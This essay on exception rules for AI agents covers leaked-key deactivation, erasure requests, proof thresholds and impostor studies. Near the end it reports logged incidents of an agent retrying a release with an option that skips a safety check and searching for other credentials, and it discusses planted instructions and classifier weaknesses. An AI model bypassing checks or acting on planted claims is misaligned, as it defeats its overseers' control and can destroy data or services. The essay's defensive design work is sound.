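> This rule applies when our secret scanner or a staff member reports that outsiders can read one of our cloud access keys. Look up the key's ID at the provider. Continue only if the leaked text belongs to that ID, the key is active, and it isn't on our list of keys we publish on purpose. These checks must be less than ten minutes old when you act. Deactivate that key without waiting for an answer. Do not delete it, change any other credential or rewrite the repository's history. This permission ends once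 the key is inactive. If somebody reactivates the key, ask them about it and do not deactivate it again. Confirm immediately and again after 30 minutes that the provider refuses the key. Save the key's usage log. Tell the developer and the person on call which key you deactivated, where it leaked, which services may have stopped and how to restore them. Remind them every day until one of them decides whether to delete the key. If you cannot deactivate it, phone the person on call at once and say that it still works.

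The sentence about reactivation stops the agent from overriding a colleague who has a good reason to keep the key active, such as a payment system that has just failed. The colleague may be making a mistake, but they now know about the leak and have the authority to decide.

The rule for an erasure request has the same parts but leaves the final decision to a person:

> This rule applies when a customer asks us to erase their data and a member of staff has confirmed the customer's identity and customer number. Restrict that customer's records the same day, so that nobody uses them for anything else. Search every system on our data map and make a numbered list of the records you find, giving each one's location and any retention period, legal claim or legal hold that requires us to keep it. Send the list to the manager and erase only the records she approves by number. Permanently erase those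 within two days of her approval, along with any copies you made while working on the request. If you find more records, ask again. If she has not answered after seven days, remind her daily, and do not treat her silence as approval. After 20 days, tell our lawyer that the one-month deadline is close. After the erasure, search again by name, email address and customer number, and add the customer number to the list of erasures to repeat if we restore a backup. Tell the customer what we erased, what we kept and why, and when the last backup containing their data will expire.

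The agent may deactivate the key before getting approval because deactivation is urgent and reversible. Erasure is neither urgent nor reversible, so the agent waits for approval. Anyone who writes a rule that lets an agent do something irreversible without approval should be able to explain why a temporary, reversible step would not work.

Either rule could cause problems in auto mode. The classifier can tell from the command that the agent is deactivating one key, but it can't check the evidence unless a hook supplies it. Under the erasure rule, the classifier may lack the context for the manager's reply. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what the classifier reads so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. If the agent asks "Shall I permanently delete the 11 records on list 12?" and the manager answers "yes", the classifier may see only the "yes". This too is an inference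 from the published design. She can avoid the problem by answering "permanently delete the 11 records on list 12".

### Approving an action in advance

A runbook is a written procedure for a known kind of incident. If the manager signs a runbook that contains the rule for deactivating leaked keys, she has approved the deactivation in advance, and the agent doesn't have to wake her.

People also seem to consider a plan more carefully than a single command. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, though the plans may have had more wrong with them. In the study with paid testers, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A manager who has time to read one runbook is therefore better placed to spot a mistake than one who is answering her fiftieth prompt.

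The signed runbook has no effect until somebody also adds it to the permission rules. This is especially important for unattended runs. The current version of Anthropic's Claude Code starts these in a stricter mode unless the firm chooses another, and it denies anything that would need approval. An allow rule for the deactivation script solves this, as long as the script checks the key itself. A rule that allows the script with any options may also allow a dangerous option that nobody thought of.

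For leaked keys, the firm can leave the agent out. A scanner can start the deactivation script as soon as it finds a key, much as Truffle Security's demonstration got a GitHub token revoked in 12 seconds. In the earlier example, with one expected break-in per hour, an intruder has about a 0.3% chance of getting in within 12 seconds. The expected loss is about $150, plus $500 for the disruption, compared with about $42,760 if the agent waits three hours for an answer. The agent can then do work that isn't urgent, such as finding out which services used the key.

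Automatic revocation works best when the trigger is easy to check and the action is easy to reverse. A key that the provider lists as active and the scanner has found in public code meets both conditions. Erasure requests are less suited to automation because somebody has to weigh the exceptions and the data can't be recovered. Anyone who can set off the alert could also use automatic revocation to shut down the firm's services.

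If the firm uses a hook to check commands before they run and the hook crashes, Claude Code normally runs the command anyway, according to Anthropic's documentation. A mistyped file name can therefore disable the whole check. The firm can choose to have such failures block the command, which protects better against a wrong deletion, but a broken hook would then also stop the agent from running the deactivation script. That is a good reason to let the scanner start the script directly, not through the agent.

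Advance approval also goes out of date. The person on call changes jobs, or the firm moves to another cloud provider and the script no longer works. The firm should give each runbook an expiry date and remind somebody well before it arrives. When a runbook expires, the agent should go back to asking for approval. The firm should also practice each runbook. Every three months, for instance, it could publish a key that has no access to anything and time how long the provider takes to refuse it.

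## Checking that a claimed exception is real

An exception rule lets an agent cut off a service or destroy data when certain facts are true, but the agent can only act on what it believes. Anyone who can convince it that a key has leaked, that a customer wants her data erased or that an intruder is in the network can get it to do the damage. The small firm's rule for erasure requests requires a member of staff to confirm first who is asking, but organizations often get that step wrong.

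### Impostors

Most of the evidence comes from people who asked for a copy of somebody else's data. Di Martino, Robyns and colleagues (2019), in *Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR “Right of Access”*, made such requests to 55 organizations in the names of two co-authors, and 15 organizations handed over the data. Fourteen of the 55 required a login, and none of these handed over data to the researchers. The other 41 handled requests by hand, and 37% of them handed it over. The researchers didn't try to take over accounts, so a login might not stop an impostor who has the customer's password.

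They told the 15 organizations what had gone wrong and how to fix it. Two years later, Di Martino, Meers and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Identification Issues in GDPR ‘Right Of Access’ Policies*, tested 40 of the organizations from the first test again, with five new volunteers. Eight of the 15 failed again, and nine others failed for the first time. The researchers made the request differently in the second test, so some of those nine may have been just as easy to fool in 2019.

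Staff sometimes notice a warning sign and grant the request anyway. Bufalieri and colleagues (2020), in *GDPR: When the Right to Access Personal Data Becomes a Threat*, report that 19 organizations sent personal data to an impostor. At least ten of them had noticed that the request came from a different email address than the customer's.

Pressure may explain part of this. Pavur and Knerr (2019), in *GDPArrrrr*, point out that a fraudster usually has to invent a reason for the victim to hurry, whereas data protection law supplies a deadline and the threat of a fine. They wrote to more than 150 organizations in Knerr's name. About a quarter of those that held data on her sent sensitive information without checking who was asking. That figure is rough, because the study used one volunteer and did not choose organizations systematically. But the point about pressure applies to any emergency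 exception, because the agent is supposed to hurry under such a rule.

There is less evidence about erasure. In 2014, Herrmann and Lindemann asked the makers of popular apps to delete accounts that the researchers had set up (*Obtaining personal data and asking for erasure*, 2016). Some makers deleted the account immediately without checking the sender's identity. The researchers don't report how many did, and their study predates the GDPR.

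Two of the later studies found organizations that deleted data when nobody had asked them to. About 3% of the organizations that held data on Knerr, probably two or three, misread her request for a copy of her data and deleted her account. In the 2022 study, a retailer erased a volunteer's data during a dispute about whether the volunteer's letter had arrived. An agent that sorts incoming mail could make the same mistake with a message that merely mentions personal data.

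A false erasure request can also be harder to discover than a false request for a copy. If somebody poses as Ms. Keller and gets her repair record erased, she may not find out until she needs it in court.

### Planted text, faulty alarms and the agent's own reasoning

An attacker can also plant a false claim in the emails, web pages or files that an agent reads. Anthropic scans what Claude Code reads for planted instructions and attaches a warning when it finds something suspicious. The scan may miss some planted instructions, so the agent should treat a claim it reads only as a reason to check. If it reads in a file that key 7 has leaked, it can check with the provider and the firm's secret scanner, but it shouldn't count the file as evidence.

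A false claim can gain authority as one agent passes it to another. When Claude Code hands part of a job to a second agent, the second agent receives the instruction as if it came from the user. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction before the handover, while it is still clear that an agent wrote it. A firm can add a record of who approved the action, when, and in what words, so that any agent told "the manager has confirmed this" also receives her actual message.

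Even when nobody is lying, most alarms can be false because real emergencies are rare. Suppose an alarm checks 10,000 logins a month and catches the one that belongs to an intruder. If it also flags 0.4% of the harmless logins, the firm gets about 40 false alarms for each real one. At 8.5%, it gets about 850. Anthropic's permission classifier blocked harmless actions at these rates, 0.4% with its second stage and 8.5% without it. An intruder alarm may do better or worse, so a firm should measure its own alarm's false alarm rate before letting it trigger anything drastic.

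With 40 false alarms a month, suspending the account each time causes 40 interruptions, while wiping the laptop each time destroys 40 people's files. An agent can therefore suspend the account when the quick alarm goes off, then use a slower second check to decide whether to do anything permanent.

The agent can also convince itself that there is an emergency. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a command to release new software failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. In another, the agent couldn't log in to a service and started searching for other credentials. Nobody had deceived it in either case. If the firm's rules allowed drastic steps in an emergency, such an agent might decide that a full disk or a locked file qualifies. It should need a fact from outside its own reasoning to confirm the emergency, and more proof than usual when the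 drastic step would also remove an obstacle to its task.

A checker can make a similar mistake about consent. In most of the failures Anthropic examined, its classifier had accepted "approval-shaped evidence", such as a vague request or the user's earlier approval of a similar action. If these failures come from the test on 52 dangerous actions, there were only about nine, so "most" could mean five. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but no version did more good than harm. That is another reason for the firm's erasure rule to require approval by record number.

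### How much proof an action needs

How much evidence an agent needs depends on what a mistake would cost. In the earlier example, deactivating a key costs $500 and a break-in costs $50,000. Let q be the chance the key has really leaked, and assume a thief would certainly use a leaked key. Deactivating the key is then worthwhile if q × $50,000 exceeds $500, so q only has to be above 1%.

Deleting a key that the firm still needs costs $20,000. Deletion is cheaper than deactivation only if (1 − q) × $20,000 is below $500, so q, the agent's confidence that the firm no longer needs the key, would have to be above 97.5%.

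An agent needs to be far more certain that an exception is real before it destroys backups. Suppose destroying them by mistake would cost the firm $1 million, and keeping them for another day while somebody checks would cost $100. Destroying them at once makes sense only if the agent is more than 99.99% sure, and an email or alarm can't make it that sure.

| Action | If the claim is false | Proof needed first |
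|---|---|---|
| Deactivating a key | Some services stop until somebody reactivates it | The provider and the scanner confirm which key is exposed |
| Restricting a customer's records | Staff can't use them for a few days | A request that identifies the customer |
| Erasing a customer's records | The customer or the firm may lose them for good | Her identity, the exact records, and no legal hold or retention duty that covers them |
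| Destroying backups | The firm may be unable to recover from its next failure | All of the above for the data they contain, and a second person's agreement |

California's privacy rules similarly require more proof for some requests than for others. DataGrail, which sells privacy software, explains that a business must verify a person's identity before deleting their data, but not before it stops selling that data. A false request to stop the sale does little damage, and the customer can reverse it. TrueVault's *How to verify a CCPA consumer request* adds that customers with an account must log in again before the business deletes anything. A business that suspects fraud must not comply until it has checked further.

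Asking for too much proof is also a mistake. Dupree, Bates and Prentosito (2026) report in *California Brings First CCPA and Delete Act Enforcement Action Against Data Broker* that regulators objected to a company that asked for part of people's social security numbers when they opted out. Di Martino and colleagues consider a copy of an identity card an unsafe check because staff generally can't tell whether somebody has altered it, and it may give the firm personal data that it didn't have before. An agent that demanded a passport from every customer would discourage honest requests and accumulate passport data that someone could steal.

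### Confirming the request and the list

The agent should confirm a claim through a channel that the person making the claim didn't supply. For Keller's request, it can send a link or a code to the address already in her customer record. *The Security Implications of Data Subject Rights* (2019) recommends such a link because it also protects a customer whose account somebody else has accessed, as long as that person can't read her email. If the address in the record changed last week, the agent should also send the link or code to the old one.

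A phone call works if the firm makes it to a number it already has, since an incoming caller can fake the number the firm sees. It isn't foolproof, because a partner may answer the phone, as Di Martino and colleagues warn. They mention a case in which the impostor and the victim were going through a divorce.

The same precaution applies inside the firm. If the agent receives an order from the manager's account to delete the backups, a stranger may control the account and would then receive any reply. The agent should have somebody phone the manager.

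Confirming who is asking doesn't show that the request covers the right data. A test run, in which the agent selects the records but deletes nothing, can reveal that the request describes them incorrectly. If the manager has asked the agent to remove "test data" and the selection includes 4,000 orders from this week, the description is wrong.

The agent should then save the exact list and delete only what is on it. If it runs the search again after the manager approves, it may find records she never saw. If a listed record has changed since she approved, perhaps because Keller has just made a warranty claim, the agent should stop and ask again.

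A firm can also test its agent with false claims. Some organizations already send fake erasure requests to their own staff, which the EDPB lists as a good practice. The firm could also plant a message about a leaked key and trigger a false alarm, using data it doesn't need. Even if the agent recognizes all 30 false claims in a test, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%, so a good result doesn't justify removing the requirement for a second person for backups.

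### What a second person adds

Requiring two approvals adds little protection if both people approve without checking. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If two such people decided independently, both would approve such a command about 75% of the time. The second person is also likely to be less careful after seeing that a colleague has approved.

It helps to give the manager and the developer different jobs, so that each checks facts the other hasn't seen. The manager could confirm why the backups have to be deleted and that no legal hold covers them, while the developer checks which backups are on the list and restores a newer one to make sure it works. The backup service should also require both logins, and the agent should have neither, because the second approval is meaningless if the agent can approve its own request.

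A small firm may not have two suitable people available at night, but it rarely needs to destroy a backup before morning. In the earlier example, each backup expires after 90 days anyway. If a backup contains an intruder's software, the agent can block anyone from restoring it until both people are back at work.

### When checking brings back the delay

Checking a claimed exception can restore the delay that the exception was supposed to avoid, even when a holding step exists. In the leaked-key example, with one expected break-in an hour and a 90% chance that the key should be disabled, a two-minute check before deactivation adds about $1,475 to the expected loss. The check saves at most $50 on average, by avoiding a 10% chance of a needless $500 disruption. The agent should therefore deactivate the key first and investigate afterwards.

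That answer depends on most claims being true. Once people learn that a message can shut down the firm's services, the share of false claims may rise. If one claim in 100 is real, the same two-minute check adds about $16 to the expected loss but saves up to $495. The firm should therefore keep the checks that take a few seconds, such as looking up the key at the provider, and add slower ones if false claims become common.

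In most of the other cases, the agent can take a temporary step that allows time for the slow checks. For example, it can isolate a laptop while somebody works out whether the alarm was real, and reconnect it if it wasn't.

Some systems have no harmless way to stop. For example, an alarm might report an intruder in the computer that controls the cooling in a vaccine store. If the agent shuts the computer down, $20,000 of vaccines would spoil within hours. If it leaves the computer running, an intruder could ruin the vaccines and perhaps damage the equipment. With 40 false alarms for each real one, an automatic shutdown saves money only if a real intruder would do more than $820,000 of damage, the cost of 41 shutdowns at $20,000 each.

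The agent may be able to take a narrower step, such as blocking all outside connections while the cooling continues. This works if the computer can run without those connections, which the owner has to find out before an alarm. If it can't, the owner needs a tested way to control the cooling by hand and somebody who can get there quickly. The agent should then call that person, report what the alarm detected and what the agent hasn't been able to confirm, and leave the cooling on until they take over.
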